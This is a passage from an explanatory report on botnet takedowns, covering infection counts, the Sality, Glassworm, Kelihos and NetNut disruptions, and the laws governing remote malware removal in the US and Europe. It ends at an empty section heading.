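The real number must be higher than that, because according to the indictment, 200,000 or more addresses were on offer at any given time. Many providers also change addresses less often than weekly, and few computers stay infected for eight years. Prosecutors wrote of "millions" of computers without explaining how they arrived at that figure, which fits if each computer used up to about ten addresses. The only exact count of computers in the indictment is 346 known machines in the Eastern District of Texas, infected between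 April 2020 and July 2022.

Researchers have occasionally measured the gap between machine and address counts directly. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) took control of the Torpig botnet for ten days, as they describe in *Your Botnet Is My Botnet*. Each bot sent its own identifier with its messages, so the researchers could count machines and addresses separately. They found about 180,000 machines behind more than 1.2 million addresses, or nearly seven addresses per machine. The ratio for 911 S5 could be quite different, since it depends on the mix of providers and the length of the count.

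A count of addresses can also be too low, because all the infected computers in an office or household may share one public address. Counting over an hour or a day instead of years removes most of the overcounting caused by changing addresses, but it misses computers that are switched off and doesn't correct for shared addresses.

The counts of 911 S5 addresses taken over short periods are much closer to one another than to 19 million. Frappier and colleagues recorded 118,804 addresses between November 2021 and April 2022, and in July 2022 Riley Kilmer of Spur said nearly 200,000 were for sale. These counts better reflect the size of the working network on a given day, while the 19 million better reflects how many connections the service misused over its lifetime, and so how many people might find a fraud traced to their address.

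### How slowly infections die out

Measuring how quickly abandoned malware disappears requires running a sinkhole and counting infections for years. The best such record comes from Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. It spread by itself through a flaw Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and later versions also used USB sticks and weak passwords.

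Computers infected with Conficker contacted their operators through domain names that the malware generated. The first versions generated 250 names a day, and a later one generated 50,000 a day from 1 April 2009. Microsoft, domain registries and security researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names, and pointed many of them at sinkholes. As a result, the operators lost most of the network and eventually abandoned it. In its review, *Lessons Learned*, the group called keeping the botnet out of its author's hands its biggest success and its inability to clean the infected computers its biggest failure.

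*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole records to track the remaining infections. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkholing began. Infections seemed to be declining even more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP, the old version of Windows on many of the infected machines. If so, much of the decline may have come from owners throwing computers away rather than from anyone removing the worm.

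In the same study, Asghari and colleagues tested whether the anti-botnet centres set up by several countries had helped. The centres worked with internet providers to notify infected customers and offered them free removal tools. The researchers compared the growth, peak and decline of Conficker across 62 countries and found no visible effect from the centres. Broader differences between countries, such as the general level of their information technology and how much unlicensed software people used, explained much more. Unlicensed copies of Windows may matter because their owners are less likely to install security updates.

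This is strong evidence that cutting off the operator does not by itself clean computers, but weaker evidence that campaigns are useless. The comparison was observational, and countries that set up centres may have differed from the others in ways the statistics did not capture. The researchers also suggested that some internet providers neglected Conficker because it was dormant, and a provider might try harder against malware that was emptying its customers' bank accounts.

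Other malware should probably fade faster than Conficker. A worm that spreads by itself keeps infecting new machines after its operators leave, so the number of infections falls only by the difference between cleanups and new infections. Conficker also blocked access to security companies' websites and interfered with Windows updates, which made it hard to remove. The 911 S5 programs did not spread by themselves, and anyone could uninstall them from the control panel, but owners had little reason to notice them. Some Avalanche infections lasted for years after the takedown, which suggests that other malware can also decline slowly.

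### Whether warnings help

When police leave the malware in place, its removal depends on someone warning the owner. Experiments show that warnings can work and that their form makes a large difference.

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, sent reports about websites distributing malware to the people responsible for them, and sent none for a comparison group of similar sites. After sixteen days, 62% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, against 45% of the comparison group. Reports with few details did about as well as no report. But the recipients were website owners and hosting companies, who have at least some technical knowledge and a business to protect.

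*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a later trial with 220 home customers of a medium-sized internet provider. All had devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, video recorders and similar equipment. The provider put some customers in a "walled garden", cutting off most of their internet access and showing them a page that explained the infection. Others received only an email, and a control group received nothing. Within fourteen days, 92% of the infections in the walled garden were gone. The emails had no observable effect compared with sending nothing.

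Between 58% and 74% of infections also went away naturally in the control group and in two other networks where nobody warned the users. Mirai lives only in a device's memory, so switching the device off and on removes it, whereas the 911 S5 programs started again with Windows. The natural cleanup rate is therefore weak evidence about 911 S5, even though it looks far more encouraging than Conficker. The failure of the emails probably does apply to 911 S5, since it concerns whether people act on a message.

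The walled garden also seems to have worked even though customers didn't understand much about the problem. Some ran antivirus software on their PC to fix an infection on a different device. But they all had a strong reason to act, and a provider that could match an internet address to a particular household at a particular time. The researchers expected the method to be hard to extend, because providers pay for the support calls and get little in return.

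The FBI's web page for 911 S5 cost little and could reach people in any country, but it was a weak measure because owners had to look for it. An owner who ignores an email from their internet provider is not very likely to search an FBI site for the name of a VPN. Stronger measures were possible in principle, because the seized servers may have held recent IP addresses that providers could have matched to customers. The Justice Department did not announce any such programme.

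### NetNut: switching off apps as well as servers

The action two years later against NetNut, one of the world's largest commercial residential proxy networks, came closer to reaching the devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that on 2 July 2026 the FBI and IRS criminal investigators replaced NetNut's homepage with a seizure notice and thanked Google, the network company Lumen, Shadowserver and others for helping to dismantle hundreds of domains. Security researchers called the botnet behind NetNut Popa.

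Poireault (2026) reported in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that the network included more than two million consumer devices. Many were cheap, off-brand smart TVs and streaming boxes that ran Android. The relay code came in a software development kit, a package of ready-made code that manufacturers and app developers build into their products. In one week of June 2026, Google counted 316 groups of attackers using addresses it suspected belonged to NetNut.

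Whether users consented is also disputed here. Researchers linked NetNut to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on NASDAQ. According to Security Affairs, Alarum denies operating a botnet and says users agree to share their bandwidth. But researchers who tested the apps found no clear request for consent. After the seizure, Alarum promised to cooperate with law enforcement.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that Google disabled Google accounts and services that NetNut had used to control its malware. Google also updated Play Protect, the security scanner built into many Android devices, to warn users about apps containing the NetNut code, and disabled those apps.

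The last of these steps acts on the device itself. Google already had its own channel to the device, so it did not have to capture the botnet's command channel or persuade the owner to do anything. This is closer to what police did with Emotet than to anything in the 911 S5 operation. But Play Protect runs only on devices that come with Google's own services, which many off-brand TV boxes lack. A manufacturer may also have put the relay code into the box's system software, where an app scanner may be unable to remove it. For boxes like these, the domain seizures were probably the only part of the operation that had any effect, and their owners are in the same position as someone who still had MaskVPN installed in June 2024.

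Google estimated that the operation had reduced the number of devices available to NetNut "by millions". The estimate covers devices the operator could no longer use, whether because an app was disabled or because a server was gone. Google did not separate the two, so the figure can't be used as a count of clean devices.

The seizure notice appeared on netnut.com, while netnut.io, the company's main commercial site, stayed online for a time. Some commentators thought the FBI had seized the wrong domain. Others replied that both domains belonged to the same operation and that the control servers, which mattered more, were already down.

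Demand for relays has outlived every one of these services. Customers of VIP72 and LuxSocks, two proxy networks built on infected computers, moved to 911 S5 when those networks closed in 2021 and early 2022. When 911 S5 closed, PIA S5 advertised to 911 S5's former customers with a nearly identical interface. Spur's *Big Socks to Fill* traced PIA S5's devices to a larger network, IPIDEA. In January 2026, Google took legal action to bring down the domains that managed IPIDEA and cut its pool of devices by millions, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*.

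IPIDEA was selling proxies again within months. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, the KrebsOnSecurity report on the July seizure, cites Google's explanation that a proxy company that has lost its own devices can rebuild by reselling access to another company's. NetNut had many such resellers, and Google believes that a number of well-known proxy brands were selling access to NetNut's devices under their own names. Seizing a supplier can therefore hurt several brands at once, but those brands can switch to another supplier without infecting any new devices.

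## Can a botnet without a central server be taken down?

Emotet, Qakbot and 911 S5 depended on servers that authorities could seize, whereas Sality's infected computers passed instructions to one another. Sality ran from 2003 until 31 August 2026, when the American security company CrowdStrike and authorities in four countries cut off its operator. CrowdStrike and two partners had disrupted another botnet, Glassworm, in May. Glassworm used servers, but its bots could look up the servers' addresses in places that are hard to shut down, including a blockchain. In both cases, the defenders succeeded by working out how a bot found its next contact and interfering with that process.

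### How Sality's computers stayed in contact

Sality began as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied the files through shared folders, USB sticks or file-sharing services. A peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008. Its only function was to install other malware. The operator sent out either a program (a "file pack") or a list of web addresses from which bots should download one (a "URL pack").

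For the last eight years, that program was mostly EggJagger, which watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency wallet addresses and replaces them with the operator's. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way. The operator could also quickly switch the network to other uses. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality bots flooded a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

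Each bot kept a peer list of "super peers", infected computers that other machines could contact directly, so that it could receive the packs. Most home and office computers can't be super peers, because a firewall or router blocks connections that the computer did not start. A bot on such a computer can contact a super peer and collect the latest pack, but other bots can't contact that computer.

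*SoK*, a 2013 study of peer-to-peer botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, measured how few bots a crawler could reach. A crawler is a program that requests a bot's list of peers, then requests those peers' lists, and so on. Over 24 hours in November 2012, the crawler received replies from 8,244 addresses in the larger of Sality's two networks. A sensor, which is a fake peer that waits for bots to contact it, received messages from 912,090 addresses. So the crawler could reach only about one address in 110.

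Peer lists go out of date as people switch off or replace their computers, so every 40 minutes each bot checked whether its peers were still online. It raised a peer's reputation if the peer answered, lowered it if not, and eventually dropped unresponsive peers. If police had seized one super peer, or even dozens, the remaining bots would have adjusted their lists and carried on.

### Replacing real peers with sinkholes

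The 40-minute check did not establish who was answering. Any computer that other machines could reach, and that replied in the right format, counted as a peer. CrowdStrike's researchers learned the format by taking the malware apart, after which they could run machines that looked to the bots like ordinary infected computers. They then changed the bots' peer lists in two ways:

1. They interfered with the check so that a bot treated its entries for real super peers as invalid and removed them. CrowdStrike did not publish the messages that did this.
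2. They inserted the addresses of sinkholes into the emptied lists, which let them follow the operation's progress and identify victims.

Rossow and colleagues had already defined the goal of such an operation. They treat a botnet as a directed graph, in which each machine is a node and an arrow runs from machine *u* to machine *v* if *v* is on *u*'s peer list. The sinkholing is complete when every live bot has an arrow to at least one sinkhole and no arrow to any other machine it can reach. If even one real super peer remains on a bot's list, the bot may still receive new instructions through it.

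A toy example shows how long isolation might take. Suppose that a bot has 20 real peers, that defenders remove one of them in each 40-minute round, and that the bot learns of no new ones. The list is empty after 20 rounds, or 13 hours and 20 minutes. If the computer is on for only eight hours a day, 12 rounds fit into a day and the list empties on the second day. But if the bot picks up one new real peer in every round, the list never gets shorter. (Only the 40 minutes comes from Sality. The other numbers are invented, and the real operation may have removed many entries at once.)

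The risk of bots learning new peers helps explain why CrowdStrike targeted the super peers first. Bots got their instructions and the addresses of other peers from super peers. Once a super peer's list contained only sinkholes, it had no real addresses to hand out and received no new packs to pass on. There were also probably few super peers. If the proportions that Rossow and colleagues found in 2012 still held, a network of 15,000 computers would have had between 100 and 400.

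The defenders could not contact the bots behind firewalls, so they waited for those bots to contact them. A firewall that blocks incoming connections generally lets in replies to messages the computer has sent. When a bot contacted a sinkhole during its regular check, the sinkhole could reply, and CrowdStrike used this exchange to purge the bot's peer list. Rossow and colleagues had tested this way of reaching bots on another botnet, ZeroAccess, where 98% of the bots that contacted their sensor also responded to a request sent back to them.

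Sality's reputation scheme made this harder. A new sinkhole started with no record of having answered, and its address spread slowly because Sality bots told one another about only one randomly chosen peer at a time. In 2012 the researchers gave their sensors three weeks to become well known before counting anything. One of those researchers, Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, also worked on the 2026 operation. He told Reuters that it was the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever conducted, Martin reported. Removing the real peers seems to have gotten around the reputation scheme, since a peer no longer on the list cannot outrank a sinkhole.

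A bot cut off from the others could still download whatever was at the web addresses in a URL pack it had already received, so the authorities acted against those addresses at the same time as they cut the links between bots. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American agencies seized Sality-linked domains in the United States, and their counterparts in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

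### Why the operator could not fix the protocol

Emotet's and Qakbot's operators could send their bots a new version of the malware, but according to CrowdStrike, Sality's operator could not easily do so because the virus was embedded in program files across the victims' disks. A new version would have had to infect the same files as the old one, and the botnet would have split instead of improving.

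Sality's history supports this explanation. The same operator ran two separate Sality networks, versions 3 and 4. Rossow and colleagues noted that version 4 fixed a critical flaw in how version 3 downloaded files, but it did not replace version 3. In November 2012 they found more than nine times as many addresses in the older network as in the newer one, and both were still running in 2026. Defenders who found a weakness in the protocol could therefore spend years preparing to use it, with little fear that an update would remove it.

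The operator could also use Sality to install a completely different bot on the same computers. Any such bot installed before the takedown would have survived it.

Each copy of Sality also checked the digital signature on the programs it received, a stricter check than it applied to peers. Defenders could join the network and rearrange it, but without the operator's private key they could not use the normal delivery system to make bots run an uninstaller. This may be why the operation isolated the machines without cleaning them, although CrowdStrike did not give a reason.

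### Fifteen thousand machines cut off

Just before the operation, Sality's operator could deliver malware to more than 15,000 computers. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports Europol's much larger figures of up to one million infected machines at the botnet's peak and more than 11 million internet addresses over its lifetime. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports the 11 million addresses as 11 million devices, the same error that many reports made about 911 S5.

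The takedown was technically difficult, but if Europol's peak figure is right, more than 98% of the botnet had already gone by then. Some of that decline probably came from people replacing old computers, and some from earlier police work. Muncaster (2026) reports in *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* that Europol had been helping to find and remove Sality's infrastructure since 2017, and that the partners held weekly calls in the last weeks.

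Most public information about the method comes from CrowdStrike. The U.S. Department of Justice confirmed that the company carried out a peer-to-peer sinkholing operation with American agencies, but did not give the number of machines or any technical detail. The 2013 study supports CrowdStrike's description of the 40-minute cycle and the reputation scheme. Werner co-wrote the study, but most of his co-authors worked at universities and research institutes.

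CrowdStrike made the result sound more final than Shadowserver did. It wrote that purged machines were permanently isolated and that all infected machines now contacted its sinkholes. But it published this a day after the operation began, when some of the computers must have been switched off and could not yet have contacted a sinkhole. CrowdStrike also had a commercial reason to present the operation as a triumph, and it had started the takedown in front of an audience at its own conference in Las Vegas. Shadowserver was using the sinkhole data to trace victims. One of its directors, David Watson, told Reuters that the next step was to find out whether Sality's creator had tried to regain control or rebuild, according to InternetUA's *США ліквідовують російську кіберзлочинну мережу Sality* (2026).

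Authorities announced no arrest and did not name the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Bashkortostan region of Russia. The operator can no longer install anything new through the network, but programs that Sality had already installed are still running. EggJagger can replace a wallet address without new commands, so victims could presumably still lose money to the operator. Like Conficker, Sality spreads without its operator, so new infections may continue.

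### GameOver Zeus and Kelihos

Defenders had manipulated peer lists before, against botnets with different strengths. The GameOver Zeus malware stole banking credentials and installed the Cryptolocker ransomware. According to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), ordinary bots exchanged peer lists, while selected bots, called proxies, supplied them with commands and collected the stolen data. If a bot could not reach any peer it knew, it turned to a domain-generation algorithm that produced 1,000 names a week.

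An attack on the peer lists alone would therefore have failed, because bots that lost their peers could have found the operators again through one of the domain names generated that week. According to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014), from 30 May 2014 the US Justice Department and its partners spread a peer list that kept the operators from introducing new peers, sinkholed the generated domain names, and disrupted the operators' back-end systems so that the operators could not react in the first hours. GameOver Zeus bots also blacklisted machines that contacted them too aggressively, so defenders could not simply flood the network with messages.

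CrowdStrike reported more than two million quarantined machines within days and called the figure a lower bound. In late 2012, Rossow and colleagues had logged fewer than 200,000 of the botnet's addresses in a day. Either the botnet had grown a great deal by 2014 or the two counts measured different things.

Kelihos, which mainly sent spam, was easier to manipulate. Each bot kept a list of up to 3,000 peers and could process as many as 500 new entries per exchange. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* calls this design a fatal weakness, because a bot merged the list it received with its own and passed on the result, which let false entries spread. The same messages contained the addresses of the operator's "job servers", but these were digitally signed. As with Sality, an outsider could change which machines a bot talked to but could not forge the operator's orders.

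Defenders took over Kelihos four times by poisoning its peer lists. After each of the first three takeovers, the operator, Peter Levashov, bought new infections and rebuilt the botnet from scratch. The developers also added countermeasures, including a blacklist of suspicious addresses, which had 1,403 entries in a version from March 2017. These did not prevent the fourth takeover, in April 2017, when the network had about 40,000 machines. This time Spanish police arrested Levashov, who later pleaded guilty, and nobody rebuilt Kelihos.

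Kelihos shows that an operator who keeps his money and software can replace a lost peer-to-peer network as readily as Emotet's operators replaced their own network. Sality's operator is still free and could try to do the same. However, a single arrest does not prove that arrests make takedowns last.

### Glassworm's four routes to a server

Glassworm's operators had been targeting software developers since at least early 2025. They published malicious extensions for code editors, hid code in packages that developers download, and used stolen passwords to tamper with more than 300 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The infected computers took orders from ordinary rented servers. Seizing those servers would not have been enough, because the operators could rent others and had several ways of telling the bots where to look. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) lists four routes:

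- **Solana blockchain.** The operators wrote server addresses into the memo fields of transactions on Solana, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can alter.
- **BitTorrent.** Bots looked up configuration data in the distributed hash table of this file-sharing network, a directory spread across its users' computers.
- **Google Calendar.** The titles of calendar events contained encoded paths to the servers.
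- **Direct connections.** Bots also contacted rented servers directly, and these delivered the malware.

If defenders had closed only the calendar entries and the known servers, the operators could have written a new address to the blockchain, and the bots would have found it. CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver therefore acted against all four routes simultaneously at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026.

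Google could delete the calendar entries, and hosting companies can shut down rented servers. But neither a company nor a court can erase an old blockchain transaction, and CrowdStrike did not disclose how it neutralised the blockchain route.

Defenders could have carried out the takedown in several ways without altering the ledger. Each entry only gives a server's address, so an old entry becomes useless once defenders control that server. The operators could still add a newer entry, however. To prevent this, defenders would have to obtain the key the operators used to sign their transactions, block the services through which the bots read the ledger, or use the last moments of control to tell the bots to stop checking it. According to CrowdStrike, every infected machine now contacts a server the company runs. If so, the defenders probably inserted their own address somewhere along the bots'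 search path rather than only blocking the old ones.

Glassworm's BitTorrent channel used a distributed hash table. Storm, a botnet of the late 2000s, also published its commands in one, and Rossow and colleagues cite earlier research showing that defenders could in principle have overwritten them. But Glassworm's bots looked for data stored under particular public keys, and normally only the holder of the matching private key can change such data. CrowdStrike did not explain how it got past this restriction either.

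There is less evidence for Glassworm than for Sality. CrowdStrike did not say how many machines were infected and mentioned no arrests or court order. Cybersecurity Dive later listed Glassworm among the targets of a campaign by law enforcement and industry, but CrowdStrike named only Google and Shadowserver as partners. Cutting the control routes could not recover the passwords Glassworm had already stolen, so anyone who had them could keep tampering with projects until the developers changed those passwords.

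### How much redundancy helps an operator

Four routes are harder to close than one. If defenders have a 90% chance of cutting any given route, and the outcome on one route doesn't affect the others, the chance of cutting all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. That leaves about a 34% chance that at least one route stays open.

| Number of independent routes | Chance of cutting all of them |
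|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 35% |

To get back to a 90% chance of succeeding against all four routes, defenders would need to succeed against each one about 97.4% of the time. The 90% is an assumption, since nobody has measured success rates for individual routes.

Success on one route is also probably not independent of success on the others. The same team analyses the same malware to prepare for every route, so if it has understood the program well, it will probably succeed on all of them. That would raise the chance of complete success above 66%. Closing the routes one at a time would lower that chance, because losing the first would warn the operators to strengthen the rest. Even if a route stays open, the operators still have to use it before the defenders close it.

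Sality had far more peers than Glassworm had routes, but this didn't make it almost impossible to take down, because defenders could attack a surviving peer again 40 minutes later. If each attempt had a 90% chance of removing a peer, one attempt at each of a bot's 20 peers would clear the whole list only 12% of the time. After three attempts at each, a particular peer would have a 0.1% chance of remaining, and the whole list would have a 98% chance of being clear.

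Defenders could repeat their attempts against Sality because the operator could not change the protocol between attempts, while Glassworm's operators could have published a new server address within minutes. Sality's peers also all worked the same way, so a technique that removed one would remove the others. Glassworm had only four routes, but each needed a different technique, and one also needed the cooperation of a different company.

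### Where each design was weak

The three peer-to-peer botnets used digital signatures to protect some of what their operators sent, but not to protect the peer lists.

| Botnet | What outsiders could change | What signatures protected | Fallback if the peers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | Peer lists | Payloads | None that CrowdStrike described |
| GameOver Zeus | Peer lists | Some parts of the protocol | 1,000 generated domain names a week |
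| Kelihos | Peer lists | Job-server addresses and download commands | A domain name built into the malware |

Rossow and colleagues argue that this weakness is inherent in the design of peer-to-peer botnets. Bots could verify one another securely only if a central authority vouched for each of them, but a peer-to-peer network is meant to avoid depending on anything central. Defenders can also get an ordinary bot's credentials by infecting a computer of their own.

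Kelihos's developers had left room in its messages for a signed list of trusted machines, which the operator could have used to win back bots whose peer lists defenders had poisoned. CrowdStrike never saw the list in use. To use it, the operator would have had to keep it up to date, and the machines on it would have become obvious targets for seizure.

Glassworm was vulnerable because it depended on other people's services. Its bots did not rely on one another, so there were no peer lists to poison, but Google ran the calendar service and commercial hosting companies ran the servers. The other two of its four routes ran through public networks that no single company controls, yet they were useful to the operators only if they led the bots to a working server.

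## Who may change software on a stranger's computer, and what harm can it do?

CrowdStrike emptied the peer lists of Sality bots, and police sent files to computers infected with Emotet and Qakbot. Both changed data on computers whose owners had not agreed to it. Leder and colleagues point out that running software on someone's computer without permission is illegal in many countries, so defenders need either the owner's consent or a legal power. US powers are the best documented because American courts have unsealed many of the documents. Between 2011 and 2025, American practice moved from sending malware a temporary stop command to deleting it permanently without asking the computers' owners.

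### Coreflood: a stop command, and deletion only with consent

Coreflood was malware that recorded keystrokes so that its operators could steal from bank accounts. In April 2011, federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants, seized five command servers and 29 domain names, and obtained a temporary restraining order. An ordinary sinkhole would not have protected the victims, because Coreflood kept collecting passwords even when its servers did not respond, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. The order therefore let the government respond from a substitute server and command Coreflood to stop running on infected computers in the United States.

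The stop command lasted only until the computer restarted, when Coreflood ran again and the server had to repeat the command. The court order did not cover removing Coreflood, so the FBI asked victims to sign a consent form for that. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that by June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm.

The FBI notified most owners through their internet providers, which received lists of infected addresses and a form letter to pass on. Its field offices contacted the victims they could identify from public records, including three airports and about twenty hospitals and health companies. Owners could opt out of the stop command.

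Nobody knows how many computers the order affected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) counts "beacons", the signals that bots sent to the substitute server, and one computer could send several a day. Beacons from the United States fell by nearly 90% in ten days. Edgar's *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (2024) describes a fall from almost 800,000 infected machines to under 100,000, but those numbers also appear to count beacons.

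Beacons from other countries fell by more than 75% over the same days, although bots there received no stop command. Prosecutors thought that antivirus companies had caught up with Coreflood once it could no longer update itself. If so, cutting off the operators was enough to cause much of the decline. The stop command still helped victims while they cleaned up. One hospital network found about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers infected, and could investigate and repair them without rushing to stop data loss.

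### What Rule 41 has allowed since 2016

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants. Before 2016, it generally let a judge authorise searches only in the judge's own district. The United States has 94 federal districts, and a large botnet may have machines in all of them. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), which proposes changes to these rules, wrote that the burden of applying for warrants in many districts gave the government a strong incentive to use civil procedures against botnets. That would explain why the government used a civil suit in the Coreflood case.

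The old rule also failed when investigators did not know where a computer was. In 2013 a judge in Texas refused a warrant for such a search. He wrote that the government's logic would let FBI agents "roam the world in search of a container of contraband", according to Courthouse News.

The amended rule took effect on 1 December 2016, according to Orrick's *New Fed. R. Crim. P. 41(b) Takes Effect* (2016). The part that matters for botnets, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), sets three conditions:

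1. Investigators are looking into a violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5), the part of the federal hacking law that deals with damage to computers.
2. The machines are "protected computers" that someone has damaged without authorisation.
3. The machines are in five or more districts.

A magistrate judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can then issue a single warrant. It lets agents remotely search the machines and "seize or copy" information stored on them, whether the machines are inside or outside the district. The first two conditions are easy to meet in a botnet case. A protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which prosecutors take to include anything connected to the internet. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so installing malware counts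 as damage.

The rule does not mention deletion, but the Justice Department treats deleting malware as a way of seizing it, on the theory that the malware is evidence or an instrument of the crime. The committee had insisted that the amendment changed only which court could hear an application, and it left the constitutional questions to later cases. Its report discussed searching for and seizing information, but not cleaning up victims' computers.

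Agents must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt. A judge can let them wait, normally up to 30 days, if earlier notice might lead someone to destroy evidence or otherwise endanger the investigation.

The committee received 44 written comments, many of them hostile. The American Civil Liberties Union and other opponents feared that a single warrant for many unknown computers could not describe the place to be searched, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires. One committee member voted against the change because a judge would hear only from the government before the search. The majority replied that judges have always issued warrants for homes this way.

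### Deletion without asking

An early test came in April 2021. Hackers had used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that organisations run on their own servers, to install web shells, small scripts that let someone control a server over the web. Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released a patch in early March. Owners removed thousands of the web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March. An FBI agent told a court that most of these owners were unlikely to remove them, because each web shell had a unique file name and many owners lacked the technical skill.

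According to the agent's affidavit, unsealed through the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), agents would open each web shell with its password, copy it as evidence, and use it to send the server a command deleting only that file. The FBI had tested the command on one of its own servers and briefed an outside expert. The warrant listed the web shells by location and did not allow agents to change how the servers worked.

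According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*, the operation removed web shells from hundreds of American computers. The exact number is blacked out in the court papers. The FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify the rest. It did not patch the servers or look for other hacking tools, and it warned administrators of this in a notice on the same day (FBI, 2021). Servers without the patch were therefore still vulnerable to new attacks.

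Lawyers disagreed about whether a search warrant was the right legal tool. Schwarz, in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*, called the legal basis questionable. Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* defended the operation as an ordinary search and seizure of evidence, and emphasized the testing. The legal scholar James Dempsey, whom Edgar quotes, said the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by entering the computers of people not suspected of wrongdoing and telling them only afterwards, if at all.

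In early 2024, U.S. agents acted against Moobot, a botnet of office and home routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. They deleted malicious files and also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. The change kept the hackers out until owners could secure the routers themselves, and the Department of Justice described it as reversible. But it went further than the Exchange warrant because it altered a legitimate function of the device.

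The deletion of PlugX, announced in January 2025, apparently reached more computers than the Exchange operation had. PlugX is spying malware, and hackers working for the Chinese government had used this version to steal files. It spread on USB sticks and contained the numeric address of a single command server. French police had gained access to that server, and the malware had a built-in "self-delete" command. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the command deleted PlugX's files and the registry entries that started it, stopped the program, and ran a temporary script that removed what was left. It did not clean USB sticks, so an infected stick could presumably reinfect the computer.

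A court issued the first warrant in August 2024, and each warrant lasted 14 days. Agents needed nine because a computer received the command only if it contacted the server while a warrant was in force. By the end, they had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. More than 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but that count has the same weakness as the address counts for 911 S5 and is a poor guide to how many infections the FBI missed. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers and published a notice on its website.

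### When the bots are in other countries

A magistrate judge in Philadelphia cannot authorise a search in Lyon, but bots in both cities may contact the same server. If that server sends both of them an uninstall command, it changes a French computer on the authority of an American court.

The FBI has responded by sorting bots by country. The Coreflood server replied only to addresses in the United States. In the PlugX operation, the server first requested each infected machine's address, then sent the self-delete command only to those that appeared to be American. This method is imperfect because an internet address gives only a rough location and a VPN can make a machine seem to be in another country. Leder and colleagues warned that cleaning only part of a botnet gives the operator time to change the rest, and that in some networks defenders cannot tell which country a bot is in. They expected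 most governments to object if a foreign force ran software on their systems, especially on government computers.

In the Emotet takedown, police outside the United States put the replacement file on the botnet's server, and American computers downloaded it too. The FBI applied for a warrant, but the police did not deliver the file under it.

In Germany, whose police led the Emotet clean-up, section 303a of the criminal code makes it an offence to delete or alter another person's data unlawfully, so police need a legal power that covers the change. German criminal procedure mainly gives them powers to collect evidence. The quarantine fits those powers fairly well, since it showed police which computers were infected. The uninstallation is harder to justify because deleting a program from a victim's computer secures no evidence. A German law that came into force in May 2021, a month after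 the uninstallation, allows the country's information security agency to order large telecommunications providers to send commands that remove a named piece of malware from affected systems. The law applies only within Germany and only to what the providers are technically able to do.

In October 2010, Dutch police took over Bredolab, a botnet used to install other malware, and ran a program on strangers' infected computers. The program only opened a window with a warning and a link to cleaning instructions. Dittrich's *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet* reports that as many as 100,000 people followed the link and as few as 55 complained formally. The police estimated 30 million infections. Even if that estimate was far too high, many of the infected computers must have been outside the Netherlands.

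Leder and colleagues read the Dutch hacking law of the time as applying only to people with criminal motives, which would mean it did not prohibit well-meant disinfection. Since 2019 Dutch police have been explicitly allowed, with a judge's approval, to enter a computer that a suspect uses and make data on it inaccessible. This power fits a criminal's command server, but it is less clear whether a suspect "uses" an infected home PC.

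France led the PlugX operation with Sekoia, a French security company, working country by country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports disinfections in ten countries under an agreed legal framework, with 59,475 commands sent to 5,539 addresses. Neither that report nor the American papers name the provision of French law used as the legal basis for the deletions. The arrangement respected other countries' authority, but it left PlugX in place wherever a government did not take part. It was also possible only because the partners already controlled the server and could wait.

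### Researchers and companies

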